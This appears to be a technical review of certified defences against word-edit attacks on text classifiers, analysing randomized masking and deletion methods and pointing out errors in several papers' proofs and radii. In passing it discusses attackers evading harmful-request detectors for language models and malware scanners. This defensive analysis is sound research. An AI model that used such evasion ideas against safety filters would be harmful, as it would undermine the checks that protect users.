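| Masking rate | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
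| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

The paper's main claim is that more than half of the texts are still classified correctly after any five words are changed on AG News, or any two on SST-2. Masking 90% of a news item reduces accuracy only slightly, since a few visible words often reveal the topic. On SST-2, training fails at the same masking rate. The classifier mislabels slightly more than half of the sentences, about as many as it would by guessing, so there is no median radius.

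Zeng and colleagues explain the difference with a sentence whose only sentiment word is "love". If the masking rate is below 50%, most copies still contain "love", and the vote can come out positive. At 90%, "love" is masked in nine copies out of ten, which leaves the classifier only neutral words.

Better training can't remove the conflict in this example. To certify even one word change, the defender has to hide each word in more than half of the copies, so most copies hide "love". The smoothed classifier can then be right only if the base classifier labels many neutral-looking copies positive. But the certificate would also require the label to stay positive after the attacker changes "love" to "hate".

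In their attack tests on SST-2 and IMDB, Zeng and colleagues masked 30% of the words. That is too few to certify even one edit, so those tests measured only empirical robustness.

### Radii that look one too high

Some of the radii in the table are impossible. At a masking rate of 40%, even a unanimous vote can't certify one edit, yet the table gives a median radius of 1 on both datasets. The paper also reports a median radius of 1 on SST-2 at masking rates of 20% and 30%.

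The two-word result on SST-2 has a similar problem. At 70% masking, each copy of a 20-word sentence keeps six words. Only 48% of the copies hide both changed words, so no vote can certify two changes to a sentence of that length.

The likely cause is a counting error in the certification procedure. As printed, it starts with zero changes and adds one each time the test succeeds. When the test fails, the procedure stops and returns the number that just failed. A correctly labelled text that the defender can't certify against any change therefore gets a radius of 1. The program that produced the results may differ from the printed procedure, but the impossible values suggest that it has the same error.

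### A factor that depends on the attacker

A second problem concerns what Zeng and colleagues call β, the share of exposed copies that the base classifier labels correctly before the attack. Suppose it labels 12 of the 15 exposed copies of the football sentence correctly, so β is 0.8. The attacker can take away at most 12 correct votes, because the other three copies were already wrong. The possible loss is therefore βΔ instead of Δ.

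This bound is valid because subtracting βΔ from the vote share leaves the share of copies that get the correct label and hide every changed word, and the attacker can't affect those votes. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

Zeng and colleagues estimate β by choosing the positions of the changed words at random. On AG News and SST-2, they drew 200 random sets of positions and 10,000 masked selections, and compared the average β with the ordinary vote share. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was below 0.000025 once the number of changed words was large enough. They therefore set β equal to the vote share in all their later experiments. They also argue that β should be well below 1 because attacked texts are fragile, and masking a changed word often restores the correct label.

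The close match was inevitable because, when the changes fall at random, every copy is equally likely to show one of them. The average of β over all possible placements is therefore exactly the vote share, whatever the classifier and however many words change. The experiment could measure only sampling noise, and it gives no information about an attacker who deliberately picks the most influential words, as TextFooler does.

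A constructed example, which is not from the paper, shows how much the shortcut can overstate a radius. Take a 100-word text and keep one word in each copy. Sixty of the words each lead the base classifier to the right label and the other 40 to the wrong one, so the vote share is 0.60. With d changed words, Δ is d/100, and the shortcut requires

0.60 − 0.60 × d/100 > 0.50.

This holds for up to 16 changes. But if the attacker replaces ten of the 60 helpful words with words that lead to the wrong label, the vote is tied at 50 to 50, and an eleventh such change makes the wrong label win. For these ten positions β is 1, because every exposed copy had the right label before the attack. With β = 1, the test becomes 0.60 − d/100 > 0.50, which holds for at most nine changes, the correct limit.

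The shortcut can also fail on an ordinary sentence. Zeng and colleagues say that a five-word sentence with two visible words passes the test for one change if its vote share is above 0.83. "I really like the movie" has ten copies that each show two words. Suppose that nine are positive and the only negative one shows "I" and "the". The vote share is 0.9, so the sentence passes. But "like" appears in four of the positive copies, and an attacker who changes it can turn all four negative, leaving a five-to-five tie.

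The overlap bound is tight for masked copies, so any formula that certifies more edits from the vote share alone must be wrong for some base classifier, and no experiment could justify it.

A defender could still use β correctly by checking every set of positions the attacker might choose. A 43-word text has 123,410 sets of four positions. For each set, the defender would reuse the same 5,000 labelled copies and count those that hide all four words and get the correct label. But the allowance for sampling error would have to cover all 123,410 estimates at once, so it would rise from about 0.012 to about 0.035, which could cancel most of the gain.

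Zeng and colleagues also credit β for certifying edits to a larger share of the input than Levine and Feizi did on images. They compare five words out of 43, or 11.6% of a news item, with eight pixels out of 784, or 1% of an MNIST image. But short inputs produce higher percentages with or without β, because the maximum number of certified edits hardly depends on length.

### What remains of the five-word radius

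The table below shows how much the shortcut matters for a 43-word text with four words visible. This is about the average length of the AG News texts in the original paper. The table ignores sampling error.

| Changed words | Copies that hide them all | Vote share needed with the shortcut | Vote share needed with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 0.551 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 0.609 | 0.679 |
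| 3 | 74.1% | 0.675 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 66.6% | 0.750 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 59.8% | 0.836 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 53.5% | 0.934 | 0.965 |

A text with a vote share of 0.80 passes the shortcut's test for four changes and fails it for five. The printed procedure then returns a radius of 5, but with β = 1 the valid radius is only 3. It returns 5 for any vote share between 0.750 and 0.836, and the valid radius is 3 for nearly all of that range. The median of five words on AG News therefore probably corresponds to a valid median of about three.

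The shortcut does not raise the maximum radius, because β is 1 for a unanimous vote either way and both tests allow at most six changes. It does overstate the radius for texts with weaker majorities, which are the most exposed to attack.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues retrained and recertified RanMASK on AG News. Their median radii at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95% were 2, 4 and 4, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original. Their classifiers were more accurate at all three rates (92.4% against 91.1% at 90% masking), so a weaker network doesn't explain the smaller radii. They also counted fewer words per text, 37.8 on average compared with about 43, which slightly lowers the radius a given vote share can support. But correcting the counting error would produce a gap of exactly one at every rate, as seen here.

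It is less clear whether the rerun also dropped the shortcut, because Huang and colleagues report their masking rates, sample sizes and training settings but not their value of β. If they kept the shortcut, some of their RanMASK radii are still too large. If they used β = 1, their radii are valid, and the new classifiers must have won larger majorities than the original ones.

Their deletion method gives a safer figure for the same news items because its formula has no β. With 90% of the words deleted, it reached 91.7% accuracy and a median radius of 3 in edit distance, which covers any three substitutions.

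### Masking documents in search results

The same shortcut appears in work on search engines. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who edits a document to raise its rank for a query. A ranking model gives each document a relevance score between 0 and 1. The certificate is meant to prove that a document outside the top K results cannot enter them if the attacker changes at most R of its words.

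The defender scores many masked copies of each document and ranks the documents by their average scores. Copies that hide every changed word keep their scores. The remaining copies are a fraction Δ of the total, and each one's score can rise by at most 1, so the attack can raise the document's average by at most Δ. If that average starts more than Δ below the Kth-ranked document's, the attacked document can't overtake the Kth-ranked one.

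Liu and colleagues report certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. Ranking quality falls by only 1% to 2% on MS MARCO, a collection of text passages and real Bing queries. But their theorem as printed does not support these certificates. It multiplies Δ by a version of β and by 1/C(T, k), the probability of one particular selection of k visible words from a document of T words. Δ already sums the probabilities of all selections that show a changed word, so the extra factor counts that probability twice.

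MS MARCO passages average 58 words. If six are visible, the extra factor is about 1 in 40 million, so the theorem implies that an attacker who replaced all 58 words could raise the average score by at most about 0.00000002. In reality, that attacker could turn an irrelevant passage into a perfect answer to the query.

Liu and colleagues' β is also harder to justify than RanMASK's. They define it from the scores of the attacked document, which the defender has not seen, and again approximate it by averaging over random positions.

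With the valid bound, certificates against such large changes would be rare. Changing 30% of a 58-word passage means changing about 17 words. Even at a masking rate of 90%, only 11% of the copies hide all 17, so the document in place K would need a lead of more than 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring search results are unlikely to have scores that far apart.

### Masking prompts for language models

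Chen and colleagues avoid RanMASK's error when they compute certificates for detectors of harmful requests. They assume the worst case for every copy that shows a changed token, which amounts to setting β = 1.

However, because the threshold is only 46 harmful votes in a million, the guarantee can stop an attacker from disguising a harmful request as harmless, but not from getting a harmless request flagged. At a masking rate of 10%, any given changed token stays visible in 90% of the copies, and the attacker needs only a tiny fraction of them to look harmful.

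## What if the attacker inserts, deletes or reorders words?

Suppose a 38-word news item has a masking certificate against three substitutions, and the attacker adds one word at the front. Masked copies of the original all have 38 positions and those of the attacked text all have 39, so no copy can come from both texts and the overlap is zero. The attacked text could therefore get any label, whatever the vote on the original was. SAFER's certificates fail in the same way, because swapping synonyms doesn't change the number of words either.

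If the attacker also removes the last word, the text has 38 words again, but the certificate still doesn't apply, because each remaining word has moved one place and all 38 positions may now differ. This problem matters in practice because published attack programs such as Clare and BAE-I do more than substitute words.

### Matching copies of two different texts

Huang and colleagues developed randomized deletion in *RS-Del* for malware detection, where the input is a program file, treated as a sequence of bytes instead of words. They write the deletion rate as p_del.

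The usual proof, which ranks all copies by likelihood ratio, is impractical here. If the defender shortens "the cat and the dog" to "the", the remaining word could be either "the" from the original. The probability of a copy is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to produce it, and the defender would need this sum for every copy of every altered text.

Huang and colleagues instead use the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "Honestly I really like the", the longest common subsequence is "I really like the". It leaves out one word from each text, "movie" from the original and "Honestly" from the altered version.

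At a deletion rate of 90%, "movie" is missing from 90% of the original's copies, and "Honestly" is missing from 90% of the altered text's copies. In both cases, those copies contain "I really like the" with some of its words randomly deleted, so each possible copy has the same probability for both texts. The two smoothing distributions therefore overlap by at least 0.90, and the attack can lower the vote share by at most 0.10, even though the texts differ at all five positions.

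In general, suppose that the text being certified has a words outside the common subsequence and the other text has b. Then

new vote share ≥ p_del^(b − a) × (old vote share − 1 + p_del^a).

The term 1 − p_del^a is the share of copies that contain at least one of the a words. In the worst case, the base classifier labelled all of those copies correctly, and none of their votes carry over to the other text. The factor in front adjusts for the difference in how many extra words must be deleted from each text.

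### Why deleting is enough

The same formula covers all three kinds of edit:

- If the attacker substitutes r words, a and b are both r, and the new share is at least the old share minus (1 − p_del^r).
- If the attacker inserts r words, a is 0 and b is r, and the new share is at least p_del^r times the old one.
- If the attacker deletes r words, a is r and b is 0, and the share of wrong votes grows by a factor of at most 1/p_del^r.

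The defender only has to delete words at random, even if the attacker inserts or substitutes words. Random deletion removes an inserted word from most copies of the text, and a word that the attacker deletes would have been missing from most copies anyway. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the defender's random edits must match the attacker's.

They also call their bound loose, because repeated words can make copies coincide in ways the matching doesn't count. This looseness rarely affects the radius, because an attacker can replace words that occur only once with words that occur nowhere in the text, and for these substitutions the matching counts the whole overlap. If the text has enough words that occur only once, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

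After r substitutions, the overlap is p_del^r, the same as under independent masking, so adding protection against insertions and deletions does not weaken the bound. RanMASK, which hides a fixed number of words, has a slightly smaller overlap. For a 200-word text with 20 visible words, its overlap after five substitutions is 0.587, compared with 0.590 when each word is deleted with 90% probability.

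The base classifier can still do worse on deleted copies than on masked ones, because deleted copies don't show where the gaps are.

### Which text is being certified?

If the attacker can only insert words, or only delete them, the radius depends on whether the defender certifies the original text or the one the attacker submits. Take two labels, a deletion rate of 90% and a vote share of 0.90 on the certified text:

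| What the attacker may do | Radius if the certified text is the original | Radius if the certified text is the received one |
|---|---|---|
| Only insert words | 5 | 15 |
| Only delete words | 15 | 5 |
| Only substitute words | 4 | 4 |
| Any mix of the three | 4 | 4 |

The vote on a text gives more information about shortened versions of it than about lengthened ones. Every possible copy of a shortened version is also a possible copy of the original, so the vote on the original already includes it. If that vote is unanimous, every subsequence of the text must get the same label, no matter how many words the attacker deletes. The vote does not include copies that contain an inserted word.

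A deployed filter has access only to the received text. If it accepts an email with a vote share of 0.90, the table's value of 15 means it would also have accepted the original email, provided the sender's only change was to insert at most 15 words.

The papers count edits in different directions. *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count the edits that turn a neighbouring text into the certified one, so their "insertion" radius is the 15 in this example. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the certified text into a neighbouring one, so their insertion radius is 5. Applying a formula from one paper in the other direction can overstate a radius by a factor of three. The results below all use the radius for any mix of edits, which is the same in both directions.

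### Certified edits to program files

Huang and colleagues tested deletion on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file and labels it malicious or harmless. On one of their two collections of Windows files, the median certified radii at deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99% were 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes. These are the largest radii that a majority vote allows at those rates. At 99.5%, the median was 137 bytes, one below the limit. Accuracy at that rate was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing.

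Such high deletion rates are possible because the files are long. A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file, which suggests a length of roughly 250,000 bytes, so deleting 99.5% still leaves more than a thousand bytes. At a 99.9% deletion rate, the median radius rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

Changing 128 bytes can be enough to evade a conventional scanner. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% against 128 edits.

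They also moved the decision threshold to favour the malicious label, because few attackers want a harmless file flagged as malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same overall accuracy. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, that requires flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies look malicious. The guarantee for harmless files becomes correspondingly weaker.

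### More than two labels

Malware detection needs only two labels. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended the proof to any number by adding an upper bound on the runner-up's vote share after the attack. If the attacker may make any mix of edits, substitutions do the most damage, because each one removes a word and adds another. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ log_p_del ( (2 + runner-up share − top share) / 2 ) ⌋,

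where the logarithm has base p_del and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula is the margin condition for an overlap of p_del^r, solved for r. In practice, the defender puts in a lower confidence bound for the top share and an upper one for the runner-up.

Suppose a news classifier deletes 90% of the words and its two largest vote shares are 0.75 and 0.10. The fraction is (2 + 0.10 − 0.75)/2 = 0.675, and its logarithm to base 0.9 is 3.73, so the radius is 3. After three edits, the top label keeps at least 0.479 of the vote and the runner-up has at most 0.371. After four, the bounds are 0.406 and 0.444, so the certificate fails. If the defender used only the top share and required it to stay above one half, the radius would be 2.

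### Deletion against masking on five datasets

When CERT-ED and RanMASK both hid 90% of the words, Huang and colleagues got these results:

| Test set | Average words | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 4 | 3 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
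| LUN | 270 | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 92.1% | 93.2% | 4 | 5 |

On the four sets of longer texts, deletion was at least as good as RanMASK on both accuracy and radius. When the radii are equal, deletion gives the stronger guarantee, because its radius covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. On the short AG-News items, RanMASK was more accurate and had a larger radius, but its radius covers only substitutions.

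CERT-ED's advantage on longer texts has exceptions. With 80% of the words hidden, RanMASK was slightly more accurate than CERT-ED on IMDB (90.2% against 89.6%) and on Spam-assassin. With 95% hidden, RanMASK had a larger median radius on Spam-assassin (11 against 10) but lower accuracy (96.1% against 97.8%).

Results by text length support the idea that masking suits short texts and deletion suits long ones. At the 90% rate, CERT-ED correctly labelled 87.3% of the longest quarter of IMDB reviews (461 words on average), compared with 81.9% for RanMASK. On the shortest quarter (92 words on average), RanMASK was slightly ahead, with 89.6% to 88.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the position of the visible words helps in a short text, but that hundreds of mask symbols may confuse the network in a long one. RoBERTa can also read only about 512 tokens, so a long masked review may not fit in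 full, while a review that has lost 90% of its words fits easily.

On Spam-assassin, CERT-ED's median radii were 3, 6 and 10 at deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. The first two are the largest possible at those rates, so only deleting more words could increase them. A radius of 6 at the 90% rate requires a vote share of about 0.97, so for at least half of the emails nearly all the copies got the right label. At 95%, the largest possible radius is 13, and the median email's vote share was between about 0.90 and 0.93. On IMDB, the median radius was only 2 at the 90% rate, so the vote shares limited the radius there.

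### Deleting more from longer texts

The best deletion rate depends heavily on the length of the text. At a 99% deletion rate, CERT-ED labelled 84.2% of the Spam-assassin emails correctly and reached a median radius of 25. On AG-News, the same rate gave an accuracy of 25.05%, about the same as guessing among four equally common topics. At that rate, about 68% of the copies of a 38-word item are blank, so almost every item gets whatever label the base classifier gives to a blank text.

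*AdaptDel* (NeurIPS 2025) therefore sets the deletion rate by the length of the text. Huang and colleagues choose a minimum rate and a number of words k to keep on average. The rate is either 1 − k/length or the minimum, whichever is higher. For IMDB, they set the minimum at 90% and k at 23. A 100-word review still loses 90% of its words, but a 460-word review loses 95%. The longer review can be certified against up to 13 substitutions instead of 6.

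Inserting or deleting a word changes the rate for the whole text, which complicates the proof. If the attacker adds one word to the 460-word review, the rate rises from 95% to 95.01%. Among copies that don't show the inserted word, those with 40 visible words become about 4% less likely, and those with 10 become about 3% more likely. With a worst-case base classifier, these differences could affect the smoothed classifier's prediction, so matching the copies is no longer enough.

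Huang and colleagues handle this with another knapsack calculation. They assume, as before, that the base classifier correctly labelled every copy that shows a word outside the common subsequence. The remaining correct votes must come from copies that both texts can produce. Copies with the same number of visible words have the same likelihood ratio, so the defender groups them by that number and fills the knapsack one group at a time, starting with the group whose copies lose the most probability. The knapsack is *bounded* because each group contains a limited number of copies, and the defender can't split a copy. Rounding makes the result slightly pessimistic. With a fixed rate, the result differs from the simple formula by less than 10^-7 in typical cases.

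The answer depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so to check a radius of 5, the defender needs to try only the 21 combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions that add up to 5. If the rate depended on the words themselves, the defender would have to check every altered text.

As printed, the certification procedure returns the first radius that fails its test, the same error as in RanMASK, but here the results show no sign of it. With a minimum rate of 50%, the mean radius on IMDB is 0.34, although the classifier labels 94.6% of the reviews correctly. If the code had contained the error, every correctly labeled review would have had a radius of at least 1.

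A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it searches the training data for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 75%. An attacker may be able to move a text into another group by adding one word. Suppose that texts below 230 words keep ten words on average and texts of 230 words or more keep five. A 229-word text with a vote share of 0.95 can't be certified against even one insertion, because copies with very few words become much more common after it, and the base classifier may have labelled those wrongly. The certificate accounts for this by returning a smaller radius near the boundary.

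### What 30 orders of magnitude amount to

Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median certified cardinality, but only with AdaptDel+ on Spam-assassin and LUN. On IMDB, AdaptDel+'s median was slightly lower than CERT-ED's.

The comparison uses CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. But *CERT-ED* also reported results at 95%, and these change the picture:

| Method | Spam-assassin accuracy | Spam-assassin median log cardinality | LUN accuracy | LUN median log cardinality |
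|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.8% | 38.7 | 98.2% | 37.7 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 90% | 97.7% | 38.8 | 97.9% | 38.9 |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 97.8% | 67.0 | 96.1% | 61.4 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 97.7% | 69.8 | 96.2% | 65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 72.7 | 95.1% | 66.9 |

Most of the gain comes from deleting more words. Raising the fixed deletion rate from 90% to 95% adds 28 orders of magnitude to the number of covered texts on Spam-assassin and 24 on LUN. AdaptDel+ adds another five or six, with accuracy about a percentage point lower. For a text of this length, one more certified edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million, so the further gain from AdaptDel+ is equivalent to roughly one edit.

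The effect of length is clearer when the methods compared have the same minimum rate. With a minimum of 90%, adapting the rate to text length raised the mean radius by 14% to 32% on the four test sets, with accuracy at most 1.6 points lower. On IMDB, the mean radius rose from 2.35 edits to 2.86. The median cardinality barely changed because texts of average length or shorter keep the old rate. On IMDB and Yelp, the gain was mainly in the longest quarter of the reviews.

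On Yelp, a harder task where the classifier has to predict one of five star ratings, every method had a mean certified radius below one edit at these settings. AdaptDel had the highest, at 0.99. It labelled 57.0% of the reviews correctly, compared with 69.3% for the classifier without smoothing.

### Moving words around

Edit distance counts moving a word as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so a radius of 2 covers moving any one word to any place.

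The general bound in *CERT-ED* gives a stronger result, in which moving a word counts as at most one substitution. The move doesn't change the length of the text, and the longest common subsequence still contains all the other words, so a and b in the notation above are both 1. A certified radius of 3 therefore covers moving any three words, even though the edit distance can be 6. Moving a twelve-word sentence to the end of a long email still counts as moving twelve words.

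Zhang and colleagues' *Text-CRS* treats reordering as a separate attack, and Huang and colleagues examine this framework in an appendix to *CERT-ED*. *Text-CRS* represents a text as a row of n slots, each holding a word vector, with padding (a blank filler vector) in any unused slots at the end. The size of a reordering is the total number of places the vectors move. Moving the first word of a full ten-slot text to the end shifts that word nine places and each of the other nine words one place, for a total of 18.

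*Text-CRS* describes deletions and insertions as a reordering combined with a change to the vectors, and gives each part its own radius:

- To delete a word, the attacker replaces its vector with padding and moves the padding to the end. One radius limits the number of changed vectors and the other limits the total movement. The defender's random copies shuffle the vectors and replace some of them with padding.
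- To insert a word, the attacker changes a vector at the end into the new word's vector and moves it into place. One radius limits the straight-line distance by which the vectors change, and the other again limits the movement. Here the defender shuffles the vectors and adds Gaussian noise.

A certificate applies only if the attack stays within both radii.

### Do the Text-CRS certificates cover a single edit?

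Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS cannot certify even one insertion or deletion in a text longer than two words. If a text fills all n slots, deleting its first word requires a total movement of 2(n − 1), because the padding that replaces the word moves n − 1 places and each of the other n − 1 words moves up by one. The certified movement radius can never exceed n, even if the vote is unanimous. With ten slots, the deletion requires a movement of 18, but the radius is at most 10. A guarantee against one deletion must cover every position, so the certified edit distance is zero. Inserting a word at the front requires the same movement as deleting the first word. For this reason, Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their experiments.

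The calculation is correct for the worst case, but many single deletions need less movement. Deleting the eighth word of the ten takes a total movement of only 4, which a large enough movement radius would cover. The worst case also assumes that the text fills all its slots. Deleting the first word of a 38-word news item in a row of 256 slots takes a movement of 74, well below a limit of 256. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a useful certificate for short texts with plenty of padding.

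The certificate may not need to limit the movement radius at all. Huang and colleagues describe the defender's shuffle as uniformly random. If every order of the vectors is equally likely, a text and any reordering of it have identical smoothing distributions, so the attacker's reordering can't affect the vote. Deleting a word would then reduce the overlap no more than masking one. The limit of n would come from a needlessly weak formula, and the defender could certify deletions anywhere in the text with the same random copies. This would not work if the defender shuffled words only within small groups. The drawback of a full shuffle is that the base classifier has to label the text without knowing the order of its words.

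For insertions, part of the objection remains even with a full shuffle, because the new word also changes a vector. If the text fills all its slots, the inserted word pushes another word out, and the certificate fails when their vectors are farther apart than the radius for vector changes. With the values that Zhang and colleagues reported, that radius is smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words in the vocabulary, so an attacker who may insert any word can look for one far enough from the word it pushes out.

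## How can a classifier stay accurate when most words are missing?

To certify four edits by majority vote, a defender has to hide more than 84% of the words, and the base classifier has to find the right label from the rest. The radius depends on the base classifier only through how often it succeeds, so the defender can improve the classifier in almost any way, for example by training it on damaged text, having another program repair each copy first, or switching to a larger model.

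### What a repair program may look at

The proof allows for the worst possible base classifier, so it also covers one made up of a repair program followed by a classifier. Suppose a masked copy reads "the actors are a ___". A language model is equally likely to fill the gap with "delight" whether the mask hides "joy" or the attacker's "bore", because it receives the same masked copy in both cases. The copies of the original and attacked texts therefore overlap at least as much after the repair as before it.

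The exact condition is that, once the damaged copy z is fixed, the probability of each label must not depend on the text x from which the copy came:

P(label | z, x) = P(label | z).

A step is safe if it uses only the masked copy, random choices, and things fixed in advance, such as a trained model, a dictionary or a description of the task. A step that also looks at the unmasked text may treat two identical masked copies differently because of what the attacker wrote under the masks, so the masks no longer hide the attacker's words.

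When smoothing deletes words, the condition also means that the repair program must not receive the positions of the missing words. If it did, the certificate would still cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which change those positions.

Repairing a damaged copy of a text cannot restore the information it lost. Repairing and then classifying is one way to classify damaged copies, so on average it cannot be more accurate than the best classifier that takes the damaged copies directly. Repair can help only if the available classifier handles damaged text poorly.

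### Training on damaged text

The most direct approach is to train the base classifier on the kind of text it will see in the vote. In each pass through the training data, the defender draws a new randomly altered copy of every text, keeps its label and trains as usual. The network learns which label is most likely given the visible words, even when they contain almost no information about it. SAFER and RanMASK both train this way. However, RanMASK needs a new classifier for each masking rate on each dataset.

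With masking, BERT and RoBERTa have a head start from their pre-training, since predicting hidden words is part of classifying masked text. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, express the connection as a formula. For a text m with one masked word,

P(label | m) = Σ P(label | m with w filled in) × P(w | m),

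where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. Classifying a masked text therefore amounts to averaging over everything the hidden word could have been. Pre-training teaches the model the second factor, how likely each word is in that position, and fine-tuning has to add the first. But BERT's pre-training hid only about 15% of the tokens, so a defender who masks 90% of the words still needs to fine-tune at that rate.

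### Filling the gaps first

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and repairs its input. It masks random words in several copies of a text, fills the gaps with one BERT model, classifies the completed copies with another and takes a vote. Gietz and Kalita fine-tuned the first model to predict missing words in news text. The second was a ready-made news classifier with no special training on masked text. Their proof assumes that the first model always fills a given masked copy in the same way, but random filling would be just as safe.

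On AG News, MaskPure was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words masked, 94.0% with 60% and 93.1% with 70%. RanMASK was 1.7 points more accurate at 60% and 1.4 points more accurate at 70%. Both methods had a reported median radius of 2 at both rates, so filling in the masked words didn't increase the radius. The comparison slightly favours RanMASK because it used RoBERTa, while MaskPure used BERT.

A radius of 2 is too high for either method. In a 43-word news item, masking hides both changed words in only 36% of copies at a 60% masking rate and 48% at a 70% rate, so the valid median is at most 1. MaskPure also reports a median radius of 1 at a 10% masking rate, where the changed word stays visible in nine copies out of ten. Gietz and Kalita follow RanMASK's certification procedure, including its shortcut for β, and these values suggest that they also copied its counting error.

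At a masking rate of 60%, MaskPure and RanMASK have the same median radius, 2. The MaskPure paper describes MaskPure as more efficient because its median radius is highest at this rate, while RanMASK's is highest at 90%. But RanMASK's highest median is 5, and the paper tested no masking rate above 70%.

MaskPure's main advantage is that the same pair of models works at every masking rate. Its slightly lower accuracy may come from choosing one word for each gap. Suppose "the actors are a ___" continues with a positive word 60% of the time and a negative one 40% of the time. A classifier trained on masked text can account for both possibilities. If MaskPure's filling model always chooses the most likely word, its classifier receives a clearly positive sentence with no indication that the decisive word was a guess.

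### Language models and diffusion models as repairers

In *self-denoised smoothing*, which Zhen Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Ji and colleagues developed further in 2024, the same large language model fills the gaps in a masked copy and then classifies the completed text. The proof still holds as long as the request to fill the gaps contains only the masked copy.

*CluCERT* compares self-denoising with plain masking on Vicuna-7B, an open language model given instructions but no training for the task. Self-denoising raised accuracy on unattacked texts from 84.2% to 90.4% on SST-2 and from 82.3% to 84.1% on AG News. These gains fit the expectation that repair helps most when a model has not been trained on masked text.

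DiffTextPure, a method by Chen and colleagues, masks or replaces each token with a fixed probability, reconstructs the text with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. Text diffusion models are trained to turn randomly masked or replaced words back into ordinary text, so their training closely matches the damage that the defender causes. A large language model with suitable instructions can also do the reconstruction. In both cases the certificate remains valid because the model receives only the damaged copy.

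An ideal repairer would choose among possible original texts according to

P(text | copy) ∝ P(text) × P(copy | text).

The first factor favours common text, which can remove the evidence a classifier needs. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a request for instructions to "hack into" a corporate network became a request to "log into" it. This helps a chatbot, which can then answer a harmless question. But if the classifier's task is to detect harmful requests, the altered copy adds a vote for the wrong label.

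With DiffTextPure, the lower bound on the vote share averaged 0.951 for masking and 0.945 for random replacement across 150 pairs of a harmful request and a detector. But the random edits affected only 10% of the tokens, so the result provides little evidence about texts missing most of their words.

### CluCERT repairs copies with the original in view

*CluCERT* aims to repair copies without expensive calls to a language model. Its steps are:

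1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the defender keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked words.
2. The defender masks random positions in this shortened text and fills each gap with a word similar to the hidden one, using WordNet, word vectors and specialist word lists.
3. A BERT model turns each copy into a vector, and the defender discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted.
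4. A large language model classifies the remaining copies, and the defender calculates a radius from their votes with RanMASK's formula.

Each of the first three steps breaks the condition for a valid proof. The ranking uses the undamaged text, so one edit can change several of the words that remain. Suppose the defender keeps the four highest-ranked words of "The plot is thin but the actors are a joy", which are "plot thin actors joy". If the attacker changes "are" to "hardly", the four highest-ranked words become "thin actors hardly joy", which differs from the original shortened text in three positions.

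CluCERT's filling step reveals information about the masked words. Its proof assumes that the original and attacked texts produce identical copies whenever the masks cover every changed word. But if an attacker changes "joy" to "bore", the defender might fill the mask with "delight" in the original and "drag" in the attacked text, so the copies differ. The proof would hold if the defender chose the replacements using only the visible context, which the paper mentions but does not do in its experiments.

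The filter has two versions. In the experiments, the defender compares each copy with the undamaged input and discards those below a similarity threshold, so an attacker who changes the input also changes which copies count. In the theory, the defender groups the copies into clusters and keeps the largest cluster. Whether a copy counts then depends on the other copies, but the Clopper-Pearson bound requires independent votes. Both versions also calculate the vote share from only the retained copies, which is the error described earlier for AuditVotes.

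A theorem in the paper states that clustering increases the certified radius, but it assumes that clustering raises the correct label's vote share and lowers every other label's. The proof also does not account for rounding the radius down to a whole number of edits. For a 43-word text with four visible words and a vote share of 0.90, the paper's formula shows that raising the share by one percentage point adds about a tenth of an edit, which rounds down to zero.

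These are the average radii reported with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts from each dataset. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

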